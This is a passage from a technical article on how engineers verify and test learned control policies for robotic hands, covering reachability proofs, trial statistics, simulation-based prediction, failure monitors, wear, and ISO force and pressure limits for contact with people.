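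A hand with 20 joints and one rigid object has a 52-dimensional state, so dimension alone no longer rules out verification. But how closely the computed sets match simulation depends on the type of system and the length of time. For an arm with ten joints, the computed range of tip positions after one second was 1.7 to 2 times as wide as the simulated range. The team also tested a single drone with a neural controller for five times its usual period. The computed set became infinitely large in 42 per cent of cases, and in the others its median volume was about 19 times the simulated volume. Dividing the starting set into eight parts lowered these figures to 24 per cent and about 6 times.

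Another way to get tighter sets is to train the controller with the proof in mind. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, did this for simulated cars and drones. They trained first for one provably safe step, then two, and so on. They recorded which starting regions had come close to failing and kept training on them. Where one controller could not cover every starting state, they trained several. Their proofs covered up to ten times as many steps as those of earlier methods. To illustrate the goal, the paper describes a drone that needs 50 steps to pass a series of obstacles. OpenAI's hand ran at 12 commands a second, so 50 steps would last about four seconds, roughly the time that hand needed to flip the cube once.

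Work on closed loops is still partly separate from work on single networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) mentions another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category for networks that control a physical system, usually one described by differential equations. VNN-COMP's original property language could not express requirements that involve running the same network several times. Version 2.0 of the language, released in 2026, addresses this and other limitations, and Ladner and colleagues report that most tools could already read most of the new files.

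### Controllers that use camera images

The aircraft networks have five inputs, each with a physical meaning. A network that takes a small grey image of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values look like noise. A useful proof needs to cover only the images that the camera could produce, but no simple equation gives the image for each state of the robot.

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) avoided analyzing images by training small controllers to imitate the image-based one. The small controllers take the physical state as input, so existing tools can compute their reachable sets. The team then ran both kinds of controller from random starting states, measured how far their motions differed, and enlarged the reachable sets by that amount.

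The size of the enlargement comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. With k measured differences in increasing order and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the difference at position

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 runs and α = 5 per cent, r is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest difference. A new run will stay within it with at least 95 per cent probability, provided that its starting state comes from the same distribution as the measured ones. The result therefore combines a proof about the small controllers with a statistical estimate about the one that actually runs. The team tested it on three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

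In the later paper *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues kept the image-based controller but replaced the camera with a network that generates the image for a given state. Earlier versions also gave this network a random input to vary its images, so a proof had to cover every value of that input, and therefore many images the camera would never produce. Removing the random input made the bounds on how safely the system behaved between 1.9 and 69 times narrower.

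The team tested four small systems for 20 steps each. On the cart and pole, interval arithmetic took less than a tenth of a second for each set of starting states. A method based on straight lines took 0.8 seconds, but interval arithmetic's bounds on the safety margin were about 53 times as wide. A more thorough version of the straight-line method narrowed the bounds by about another quarter but took 53 seconds. The team chose the 0.8-second method because covering all the starting states takes thousands of such calculations. After 800 seconds, the team had determined whether the pole would stay within 12 degrees of upright for about 92 per cent of the starting states, with the other 8 per cent still unknown.

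These proofs concern the drawn images. On average, the motion of three of the systems with drawn images differed from their motion with real ones by less than 1 per cent of each variable's range. For a simulated car braking behind a stopped vehicle, the average difference was 4.5 per cent. An average does not limit the worst case, so a proof about the drawn images does not strictly apply to the real camera.

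### Proofs that include contact

Most of the systems above move smoothly, but a hand keeps switching between contact modes, and there are usually too many for a verification tool to analyze one by one.

Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, found a way to avoid listing the modes. Let λ be the force at a contact and g the gap between the surfaces. Both must be at least zero, and they cannot both be positive, because surfaces that are apart exert no contact force. In symbols,

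λ ≥ 0, g ≥ 0 and λg = 0.

A ReLU obeys conditions of exactly the same form. For any input z, the output y = max(0, z) is the only number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0.

An active neuron corresponds to a closed contact and an inactive neuron to an open one. The team could therefore combine the network and the contacts into one system of conditions, with one variable for each neuron and at least one for each contact.

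To prove that this system settles at its target, they searched for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and falls at every step. A familiar example is the energy of a system slowed by friction. Their function depends on the state, the contact forces and the neurons' outputs, so its formula changes automatically from one mode to another.

The systems were very small. One was a cart balancing a pole between two soft walls, with a state of four numbers. Another was a box pushed along a surface with friction, with a state of two numbers. The largest had five carts that push against one another, with five numbers in the state and four contact forces. Each neural network had 20 neurons and ran alongside a conventional linear controller. Finding a proof took about two seconds.

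The computation time grew roughly with the fourth power of the number of neurons in the network. The five-cart problem took 195 seconds with 60 neurons and 1,365 seconds with 100. The 100-neuron network needed a computer with 16 GB of memory, and that computer ran out of memory with 140 neurons. At the same rate of growth, a network with 1,000 neurons would take three to five months, even with enough memory.

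The proofs also use simplified physics. The equations for the pole are accurate only when it is nearly upright, but the stability proof covers every angle in the model, including those at which a real pole would behave quite differently. The team could prove only that the box ends up near the target, because friction can stop it before it arrives. A hand that positions a cube by sliding it would have the same problem.

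More recent work involving contact has avoided some of these limits by proving narrower claims. The certified plan for an Allegro hand, described earlier, covers a real hand's joints and contacts, but only for one planned 90-degree turn of a cube. Shen and Chou applied their method to a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object across a table, and planned about ten times a second on the real arm. Their guarantee applies to a network that had learned how the object moves, not to the object itself. They describe the hardware test as qualitative and list contact-rich motion as a remaining challenge for their method.

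### What a proof about a hand would need

The physical model would have to be sound, meaning that the set of states it predicts always contains the true one. A single friction coefficient cannot guarantee this, so the model needs a range for friction, as well as for delay, tendon stretch and fingertip softness. The model also needs an allowance for error in Coulomb's law of friction, which is only approximate.

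Whether a proof succeeds depends on these ranges, as the glass of water from the beginning shows. Each of two fingertips carries 1.5 N and presses with 4 N, so the glass stays in place only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.375. If the conditions allow anything from 0.3 to 0.5, the grip can't be proved safe, because the hand could actually drop the glass. If they allow only 0.4 to 0.5, each fingertip needs to press with at least 3.75 N, so 4 N is enough. But suppose the true grip force is between 3.9 and 4.1 N, and the errors of a few steps have widened the computed range to between 3.5 and 4.5 N. The proof then fails even though the hand would have held the glass. Because the computed range includes forces below 3.75 N, the tool has to follow both a held glass and a falling one from that step on.

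The proof would also need a set of possible sensor readings. In the experiments by Geng, Li and colleagues, two numbers determined each image. An image of a hand holding an object depends on at least 26 numbers, 20 for the joint angles and six for the object's position and orientation. It also depends on the lighting, the background and the object's surface. Dividing each of the 26 ranges in half would produce about 67 million combinations. Touch sensors add more inputs, 600 on the XHand, and their readings depend on how the rubber deforms.

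A policy is easier to analyse if it receives positions instead of images, as OpenAI's did. But a proof would then have to bound the errors of the separate vision network. That requires the maximum error, and OpenAI reported averages.

Some features of recent policies make verification harder. For a policy with a memory, such as OpenAI's, the reachable sets would have to include the memory's contents. Policies that draw their actions at random, such as EgoScale's, would need a proof that covers every possible draw. Policies that take written instructions would also need a defined set of sentences.

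Finally, someone has to state the task formally. This is feasible for turning a cube, because the scoring rules already limit angle and time. The properties in the studies above likewise limit a few measurable quantities. Separating one card from a deck is harder to express, because the formula would have to define when two thin, flexible cards count as separate. The 35 aircraft networks that broke an unsuitable property suggest that even a short formula would need several revisions.

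### Properties that are easier to prove

An engineer can reply that a proof does not have to cover the whole task. Some useful properties of a hand's controller are simple to prove for a network of any size. Suppose each joint may receive only commands between u_min and u_max. The engineer can pass the network's output π(s) through one more operation,

u = min(u_max, max(u_min, π(s))),

and the command then stays within the limits for every possible reading s. Some policies have such limits built in. OpenAI's chose from 11 fixed changes in angle for each joint, so it could never request a larger one. If the largest change is 10 degrees and the policy runs 12 times a second, it cannot move a joint's target faster than 120 degrees a second.

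These guarantees are useful because they prevent a faulty network from sending a command that damages the hand. But they are no evidence of skill. The proof relies only on the added operation, so it would hold equally well for an untrained network or one that never moves the hand.

A limit on commands does not directly limit what happens to the object, either. The joint controller in the earlier example adds 1 N per millimetre, so a target 20 mm beneath the surface of a glass produces 20 N, although the same target would be harmless in empty air. Limiting the force requires a limit on the motors, separate from the policy. The joint angles can also leave the permitted range while the commands stay inside it, for example when a heavy object pushes a finger back.

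Properties like those of the aircraft networks fall between these simple limits and the full task. An engineer might want to prove that the fingers never open when the cube is close to the edge of the palm. This property concerns a single decision, so proving it needs no model of contact, and current tools may be able to do it for a policy with a few dozen inputs if the input ranges are narrow. Wide ranges are much harder. Splitting each of an aircraft network's five input ranges in half gives 32 regions to check, while doing the same for the 54 inputs of OpenAI's cube policy gives about 2 × 10^16. Tools can avoid many of these splits, but not reliably.

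Such a proof would also apply to the cube's measured position, not its true one. If the cameras measure the cube as 2 cm further from the edge than it is, the policy can satisfy the property and still open its fingers as the cube begins to fall.

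## What repeated trials show about a learned policy

Proofs cannot yet cover a whole manipulation task, so engineers judge a learned policy mainly by running it many times and counting the successes. The success rate depends partly on chance, on how each trial begins and on the condition of the hardware. The most careful studies of these influences used robot arms with two-jaw grippers. Their statistical methods work just as well for hands with many fingers, but their success rates do not apply to those hands.

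### What a small number of trials can show

OpenAI's robotic hand completed the full Rubik's cube sequence in two trials out of ten. The observed success rate is 20 per cent, but the policy's true rate, the share of successes in an endless series of such trials, could be quite different. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, here about 3 to 56 per cent. A policy with a true rate at the lower end would get two or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one at the upper end would get two or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time.

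| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% to 34% |
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 18% to 23% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a policy's success rate takes roughly four times as many trials. Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one to the same precision, because chance affects both results. If both succeed about half the time, 50 trials each give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The detectable difference falls to about 14 points with 200 trials each and rises to more than 50 points with ten each.

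A different calculation applies when a policy never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a hand fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. This is 1,000 multiplied by 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At two minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, the testing takes 100 hours. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700 trials.

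These formulas assume that the trials are independent, so that one result does not help to predict another. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 trials by using five starting positions ten times each. If the policy always fails from one of them, the ten failures reveal only one weakness. When ρ is the correlation between two results from the same position and m is the number of trials per position, n trials tell the evaluator about as much about other positions as

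n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 50 trials are worth about 14.

The tr conditions must also be as varied as those in use. If 1 per cent of the glasses in a kitchen are greasy and the hand drops half of those, it fails on average at least once in 200 attempts, but 3,000 successful trials with washed glasses would not reveal this.

Finally, the hardware has to stay the same across all the trials. At DeXtreme's pace of 10 to 15 trials between rests, 3,000 trials would take 200 to 300 sessions, and repairs during that time would change the hand being tested.

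### Blind trials at Toyota

Toyota Research Institute designed an evaluation to control for several of these problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the institute's LBM Team tested whether a policy learns a task better if it has first been trained on many others. "Large behaviour model" (LBM) is the team's term for a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team trained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned copies for individual tasks. For comparison, it trained policies with the same architecture from scratch on one task each.

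The robots had two arms with a parallel-jaw gripper on each. Their tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the middle of a table to installing a bicycle brake rotor. In the longest tasks, a robot cored and sliced an apple, then wiped the knife and put it away. For each combination of task, policy and test condition, the team ran either 50 real trials or a set of simulated ones, usually 200. The results cover 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

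The people running the real robots did not know which policy was in control. They ran every policy in random order from the same starting scene before moving on to the next, using a camera overlay to put the objects back in place between runs. Any change in the light during the afternoon therefore affected all the policies about equally.

Evaluators scored each trial by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 trials, a total that includes earlier rounds, and disagreed with the evaluators about success in 2.3 per cent of cases. This error rate matters little when the policies succeed about half the time. But it is more than 20 times the failure rate that an engineer would want to rule out with 3,000 trials without a failure, so such a test would need more reliable scoring.

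Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned policies did better than those trained from scratch, both in simulation and on the robots. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the training, the fine-tuned policy did detectably better on three and worse on one. The other 12 showed no detectable difference, even with 200 trials per policy. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, the fine-tuned policy did detectably better on ten tasks and worse on one. A study of only a few tasks under familiar conditions might well have concluded that the extra training made no difference.

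Experience with other tasks also reduced the need for demonstrations. A policy fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the demonstrations for setting a breakfast table got further through the task than one trained from scratch on all of them. The policy trained from scratch never finished the task in 50 trials, but by the 3/n rule its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

The two simulated tasks on which fine-tuning hurt performance probably need different explanations. On turning a cup upside down under familiar conditions, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 33.5 per cent of 200 trials. In 89 of them, the robot never left its starting pose, which is a clear fault. On stacking plates under changed conditions, the team watched the trials and found no consistent cause. A single odd result is weak evidence, because the statistical tests allowed up to a 5 per cent chance of a false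 difference on each task, and the chance of at least one across 16 tasks could be as high as 56 per cent.

The Toyota team cautions that success rates on their own mean little. It made the tasks hard enough for policies to succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. It could have raised the rates by using a narrower range of starting positions. The time limit can also change the rate. Policies turned a mug upright more often on the real robot than in simulation, but when the team applied the simulator's shorter time limit to the real trials, the success rate dropped to about the level in simulation.

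The intervals also don't account for the variation between training runs that DeXtreme's developers noticed. The Toyota team tested only one trained version of each policy because repeating the whole evaluation for several would have cost too much. After the trials, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. In a smaller simulated test, correcting the error made little difference under familiar conditions but improved performance when conditions changed. The team says that choices such as how to scale data often matter more than the architecture, and warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

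### Deciding when to stop

Fifty trials per policy can be more than enough to detect a large difference but far too few to detect a small one. An evaluator may therefore want to run ten, check the result and continue until the difference is significant, but each check adds another chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator applies an ordinary 5 per cent test at five evenly spaced points, the probability of finding a significant difference at least once is about 14 per cent.

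*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced STEP, a method that lets an evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials per policy, N, and an acceptable probability of a false result, α. STEP spreads α evenly over the trials, so the total probability allowed so far rises by α/N with each trial of each policy. With N = 50 and α = 5 per cent, it is 0.1 per cent after the first trial of each policy and 0.5 per cent after the fifth.

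The program then works out in advance the scores at which the evaluator should stop. It calculates how often two equally good policies would reach each possible score, whatever their shared success rate, and chooses as many stopping scores as it can within the allowance. Suppose the new policy has succeeded in all five trials and the old one has failed in all five. If the policies were equally good, the chance of this would be at most (1/4)^5, or about 0.1 per cent, so stopping there uses only a fifth of the allowance. Equally good policies would reach a score of three successes to two far too often for the evaluator to stop there.

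When a two-armed robot folded a towel using an early and a late version of the same policy, the early version succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 trials and the late one in 92 per cent of 50. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In another experiment, a policy for wiping up a spill succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 28 per cent with a different towel and mug, and 8 to 13 trials with each set of objects were enough. Both experiments repeated a small set of starting positions, so the results apply mainly to those positions.

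Smaller differences required far more trials to detect. On a task in which a robot put a carrot on a plate, one policy succeeded in 59 per cent of trials with one mixture of clutter and 68 per cent with another. A comparison of two policies on the same task gave 68 and 76 per cent. After 100 trials on each side, STEP could not settle either comparison. If the true rates equal the observed ones, an ordinary test would need about 450 to 500 trials on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting each difference.

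STEP saved the most trials on a simulated cube-stacking task, in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3 per cent of trials. It reached a decision after 225 trials of each policy, about a third fewer than the next best method. On some easier comparisons, an older method stopped slightly sooner.

Stopping the trials early shows which policy is better but gives only a rough estimate of how good that policy is. A policy that succeeds in 21 of 23 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 72 to 99 per cent. That may be enough for a manufacturer choosing between two policies, but one deciding whether the hand is ready for a kitchen would have to keep testing.

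### Comparisons across laboratories

A policy can also do well in one laboratory because the table, cameras and objects there happen to suit it. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) spread their trials across seven academic institutions that all had the same model of robot arm, with a parallel-jaw gripper. Each evaluator arranged a scene, made up an instruction and received two policies from a central server without knowing which they were. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and recorded which one was better and why. Only the two runs within a pair had to match, so the next comparison could use a different scene.

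To combine the results, the team started from the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the method for learning rewards from people's choices. It gives each policy an ability θ and predicts the probability that A beats B from the difference θ_A − θ_B. But some tasks are so easy or so hard that the comparison reveals almost nothing, so the team added a difficulty τ for each type of task. Leaving out a further term for policies that are unusually good at one type, the probability that A succeeds where B fails is

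σ(θ_A − τ) × (1 − σ(θ_B − τ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose policy A has an ability of 1 and policy B has an ability of 0. On a task of difficulty 0, A succeeds where B fails in 37 per cent of comparisons, and B succeeds where A fails in 13 per cent. On a very easy task, of difficulty −4, these figures fall to 1.8 and 0.7 per cent, because both policies nearly always succeed. The algorithm estimates the difficulties and abilities together from the evaluators' preferences.

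Evaluators in the network made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. Atreya and colleagues used the average progress scores from all these trials as a reference ranking. The ranking from paired comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The test somewhat favours paired comparisons, because the reference ranking used the same scenes and tasks as they did, and some of the same trials, while the conventional evaluation used its own.

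Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Paired comparison can therefore capture some differences in how a robot moves that an outcome test misses. However, it cannot show whether a policy is good enough to use, since the best of seven policies may still fail most of the time. It also cannot easily isolate the effect of one change, such as a different camera angle, because everything else in the scene varies too.

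Neither STEP nor RoboArena tested turning an object within a hand. STEP's statistics would work unchanged for this task because they use only successes and failures. RoboArena would be harder to adapt. It runs policies on remote servers, which caused negligible delay for the slow tasks in the study, but Atreya and colleagues expect faster tasks to need at least some local computing. Tightening a hand's grip as an object starts to slip is one example. The laboratories would also need hands of the same model in similar condition.

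### Predicting untested conditions

Even thousands of trials on a real robot cover only the conditions someone has set up. A simulator can cover many more, but this is useful only if its results agree with the real robot's. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* describes how SIMPLER, a framework for testing policies in simulation, tries to improve this agreement. SIMPLER uses system identification to make the simulated robot respond like the real one, and image editing and matching to reduce the visual differences.

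Researchers often measure how well a simulator agrees with real trials by the correlation between simulated and real success rates, or by a ranking score that penalises the simulator for putting two policies in the wrong order, with a larger penalty when the real difference between them is larger. Neither measure requires the simulated rates to be accurate. If a simulator gave every policy exactly half its real success rate, the correlation would be perfect and the order correct, but an engineer could not use the simulated rates to decide whether a robot was safe to sell.

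In the earlier comparison of five gripper tasks, simulation predicted the ranking of the training methods fairly well. But for the policies trained with every kind of variation, simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 15 percentage points. For in-hand manipulation, simulation predicted even the ranking incorrectly for OpenAI's block-turning policies and for DROP's two planners. Atreya and colleagues point out that even simulators designed for visual and physical accuracy often support few kinds of task.

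A learned video model could replace the simulator. It would generate the next camera image from the current one and the policy's commands, then feed it back to the policy, so nobody would have to program the physics. But video does not record contact forces, so an engineer would have to compare the model's predicted drops and slips with those of a real hand before relying on it.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how a change in the scene will affect a policy without running the robot in the changed scene. RoboART first uses an image generator to edit ordinary images from the robot's cameras, for example by adding a person beside the table or turning the light blue. A second model checks that each edit matches the request.

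RoboART then feeds the edited images to the policy and compares the numbers inside its network with those that familiar images produce. If the difference is large enough, it flags the image as an anomaly. Both test policies failed in about 35 per cent of ordinary trials, so the team set the threshold to flag about 35 per cent of ordinary images. If a change of lighting raises the proportion of flagged images to 60 per cent, RoboART predicts that the success rate will fall from about 65 per cent to 40 per cent.

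The team tested RoboART's predictions with more than 500 real trials in 12 changed conditions. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. On average, the predictions were wrong by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. RoboART's ranking of the conditions correlated with the real ranking at 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second.

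Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per condition, which is fair for the first policy. With 20 trials, even a perfect prediction would differ from the measured rate by 7 to 9 points on average when the true rate is between 20 and 80 per cent. An average error of 19 points is about twice as large, so some of it must come from the method.

The predictions were still useful for deciding what data to collect. The team recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART rated worst for the first policy, then trained that policy further. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other changes of lighting and background for which the team had collected no new data.

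The experiments involved grasping objects with a gripper. RoboART can detect only changes that appear in the camera images, a limitation that would matter more for a hand. A heavier object, a wet fingertip or a slack tendon may look the same as before. RoboART also uses only the first image of each trial, taken before the gripper touches anything. An engineer could use it to find out whether new lighting will stop a hand from locating a screwdriver, but not whether the hand will be able to turn it.

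### Detecting failures as they happen

A monitor that runs alongside the policy may detect a failure that engineers did not predict, in time for the robot to stop or call for help. Many monitors use the same kind of anomaly score as RoboART, but calculate it while the robot is working. Conformal prediction, the statistical method used earlier to turn measured differences into error bounds, can set the alarm threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. This guarantee holds only for conditions like those used to set the threshold, and it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

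False alarms can be a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose a hand makes 10,000 grasps a day and fails on one in 1,000. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of good grasps will catch nine or ten failures a day and raise about 500 false alarms. If an operator has to check each alarm, they will find nothing wrong in about 98 per cent of cases.

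The alarm also has to come while there is still a safe way to respond. *Knowing Their Limits*, a September 2026 announcement from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes work with Siemens on this problem. A humanoid robot falls over if its power is cut, so the researchers had it return to a neutral standing pose instead. This can also be dangerous if the floor is slippery, people are close by or the robot is holding something. The researchers searched in simulation for rare situations in which the robot could not stop safely. They then built a monitor, PRISM, that warns an operator when the robot may be entering one.

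Siemens demonstrated PRISM on a commercial humanoid. The announcement calls the demonstration a success but gives no rate of missed or false alarms, and the work concerns the whole robot's balance. A hand needs its own definition of a safe stop. If a hand is carrying a glass, opening the fingers will drop the glass, while freezing them midway through a change of grip may leave it resting on two fingertips. A monitor for in-hand manipulation would therefore have to warn before the fingers let go, when there may be little sign that anything is wrong.

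### Records from the workplace

Laboratory trials last minutes, but customers want to know how a hand performs over months. RLWRLD, a company that trains policies for five-fingered hands, claims a success rate of 86.8 per cent for its RLDX-1 model on real tasks with a humanoid, according to the trade publication R&D World. The company puts two competing models at roughly 40 per cent. RLDX-1's training included that humanoid, which may explain part of its lead. If the claimed rate held in a workplace, the robot would fail about 130 times in every 1,000 attempts.

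Carl Choi, president of RLWRLD's American branch, said at a company event, "Benchmarks reward what's measurable, but customers pay for what's reliable." RLWRLD now sends engineers to its customers' sites to break the work into small tasks and record employees doing it. One of its partners, Lotte Hotel in Seoul, aims to use the robots behind the scenes by 2029.

R&D World also describes a FANUC factory where about 50 conventional robots build other robots and production can continue for up to 30 days without supervision. This kind of record is more useful than a success rate because it includes the time between interventions. But the factory's designers built the whole process around the robots, so its record does not show how long a dexterous hand could work unsupervised in a hotel kitchen.

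A useful record for a hand would include the hours it worked, the tasks it attempted, every intervention and every repair. Pei recommends that evaluations report interventions and damage along with the outcome, force and precision. A success rate can be misleading if the interventions aren't reported. Suppose a robot finishes 990 of 1,000 half-minute tasks, but a person helps with 50 of those it finishes. It completes 99 per cent of the tasks, but only 94 per cent without help. Someone has to step in about once every ten minutes, so the robot can't be left alone.

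### Testing a hand that wears out

Durability figures for hands come mostly from manufacturers. Pei cites the manufacturer's claim that the Wuji Hand, which has 20 active degrees of freedom, lasts for more than 300,000 grasp cycles. A hand that grasps about every ten seconds around the clock completes 8,000 to 10,000 cycles a day, so it would reach 300,000 in 30 to 38 days. ORCA, an open-source tendon-driven hand, completed 10,000 consecutive cycles without a failure in its developers' test. That is a good result for a research hand, but it equals only a little over a day of such work.

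A hand can also become unreliable long before it breaks, as its tendons stretch and go slack. Pei notes that tendon-driven hands need tensioning and calibration for this reason. Some designs are easier to maintain, such as ORCA, which has joints that dislocate before they break and a ratchet that tightens its tendons. But a repair also changes the hand, and the policy may behave differently with the new part.

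Wear undermines the 3/n rule because it changes the failure rate. Suppose the chance of dropping an object is almost zero on a new hand and rises steadily to 1 per cent after 300,000 grasps. A test of the first 3,000 grasps would have an 86 per cent chance of finding no failures, in which case the engineer would conclude that the hand fails less than once in 1,000 times. That would be true during the test, but the failure rate would pass one in 1,000 after 30,000 grasps, on the third or fourth day of continuous work.

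Testing several hands of different ages would be more informative than running all 3,000 trials on a new one, and would also show how much hands of the same model differ. But it would be expensive, and many hands may not last long enough for a thorough test. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics says that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. The Spectrum article concludes that hands that fit everything into the size of a human hand are, for now, suitable only for research and demonstrations.

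Once a hand is reliable enough to work, its daily use can provide more trials than a laboratory can run. A hand that makes 10,000 grasps a day and fails once in 1,000 would be expected to fail about ten times a day. If that rate stayed the same, 20 or more failures would occur by chance on fewer than 1 per cent of days, so a day with that many would be a good reason to inspect the tendons. This requires a dependable way to count failures, such as a scale under the tray or a sensor in the object, because a policy that estimates its grip wrongly may also record the wrong outcome.

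## Safety limits outside the policy, in standards and law

Counting failures shows how often a hand goes wrong, but people who work beside it also need to know how badly one failure could hurt them. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that gets 99 per cent of its 10,000 daily movements right still makes 100 mistakes a day.

Engineers can limit the harm from a learned policy's mistakes with a safety function, a separate mechanism that reduces a hazard whatever the main controller does. For example, a circuit can cap the current to a finger's motor, and an engineer can analyse that circuit completely.

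### Limits based on pain

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. ISO (2025) published the current edition of Part 2 in February 2025. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of Part 1 includes requirements for robots that work alongside people that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

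ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways to protect people near a robot. One is to slow or stop the robot when somebody comes near, which is of little use when the robot has to hand that person a cup. Another, called power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people as long as each contact stays below a limit for the part of the body touched.

IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software, explains that the limits depend on whether the robot pushes a body part that can move away (transient contact) or clamps one that cannot (quasi-static contact). A robotic hand can do both, by knocking somebody's wrist or closing on their thumb. Force limits matter most for broad contacts and pressure limits for sharp edges. A force of 5 N produces 5 N/cm² through a pad of 1 cm², but 100 N/cm² through an edge of 0.05 cm².

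In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) describe most of the original limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary, because they came from a literature survey whose data nobody had verified. The team tested 112 people and proposed new limits for impacts and pinches from blunt and semi-sharp surfaces. Other researchers have struck pig skin to learn which collisions cause injury, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*.

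Studies with volunteers usually measure pain. A 2022 study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, recorded the force and pressure at which contact began to hurt and the most that people could bear. Like ISO/TS 15066, it used the third quartile as its representative value. Three-quarters of the measured thresholds lie below that value, so contact at a pain-onset limit set this way would hurt about three-quarters of the people tested.

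The study's values for the onset of pain were lower than the limits in ISO/TS 15066, and its values for maximum bearable pain were higher. Even at the bearable maximum, very few volunteers had minor bruises. A contact at the ISO limit would therefore hurt most people similar to the volunteers but probably not injure them. A frail resident of a care home may bruise more easily.

Clamping is a particular concern with robotic hands because they squeeze objects in normal use. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* identifies clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries from industrial robots.

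### A speed cap and a grip cap

The following example uses invented limits to show how a designer could turn them into settings for a hand. Suppose a person's finger may receive at most 100 N in a brief collision. If the finger is resting on a table, it cannot move away, and its tissue compresses like a spring of stiffness k until it has absorbed the energy of the moving robot part. For a part with effective mass m and speed v,

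½ m v² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(mk).

Let k be 50 N per millimetre, or 50,000 N per metre. A robot finger with an effective mass of 0.2 kg could then move at up to 100/√(0.2 × 50,000) = 1 metre per second. If the arm is moving the whole hand, the effective mass at the same fingertip might be 5 kg, and the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second.

For clamping, suppose the pressure limit is 200 N/cm² and the narrowest part of the robot's fingertip has an area of 0.2 cm². The fingertip may then press with at most 40 N. If the fingertip is 8 cm from the joint that drives it, the designer can cap the joint's torque at 40 × 0.08 = 3.2 N·m.

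But this cap protects people only at the fingertip. A person's finger caught 2 cm from the joint would receive 3.2/0.02 = 160 N, because the same torque acts over a shorter distance. Lowering the torque cap to 0.8 newton-metres would reduce the force there to 40 N. The fingertip could then press with only 10 N, which is enough to hold the wet glass from the beginning at 6 N per contact.

It would not be enough for a heavy tool. A 3 kg drill weighs about 30 N. If two opposing fingers hold it by friction alone, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, each must press with 30/(2 × 0.3) = 50 N, which exceeds even the original cap. A hand that wraps its fingers around the handle can support part of the weight from below and press less hard. Still, a designer who wants one hand to lift heavy tools and work next to people may find that no single cap suits both jobs. The conflict is realistic, since Pei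 lists a 20-DoF hand rated for a 30 kg payload.

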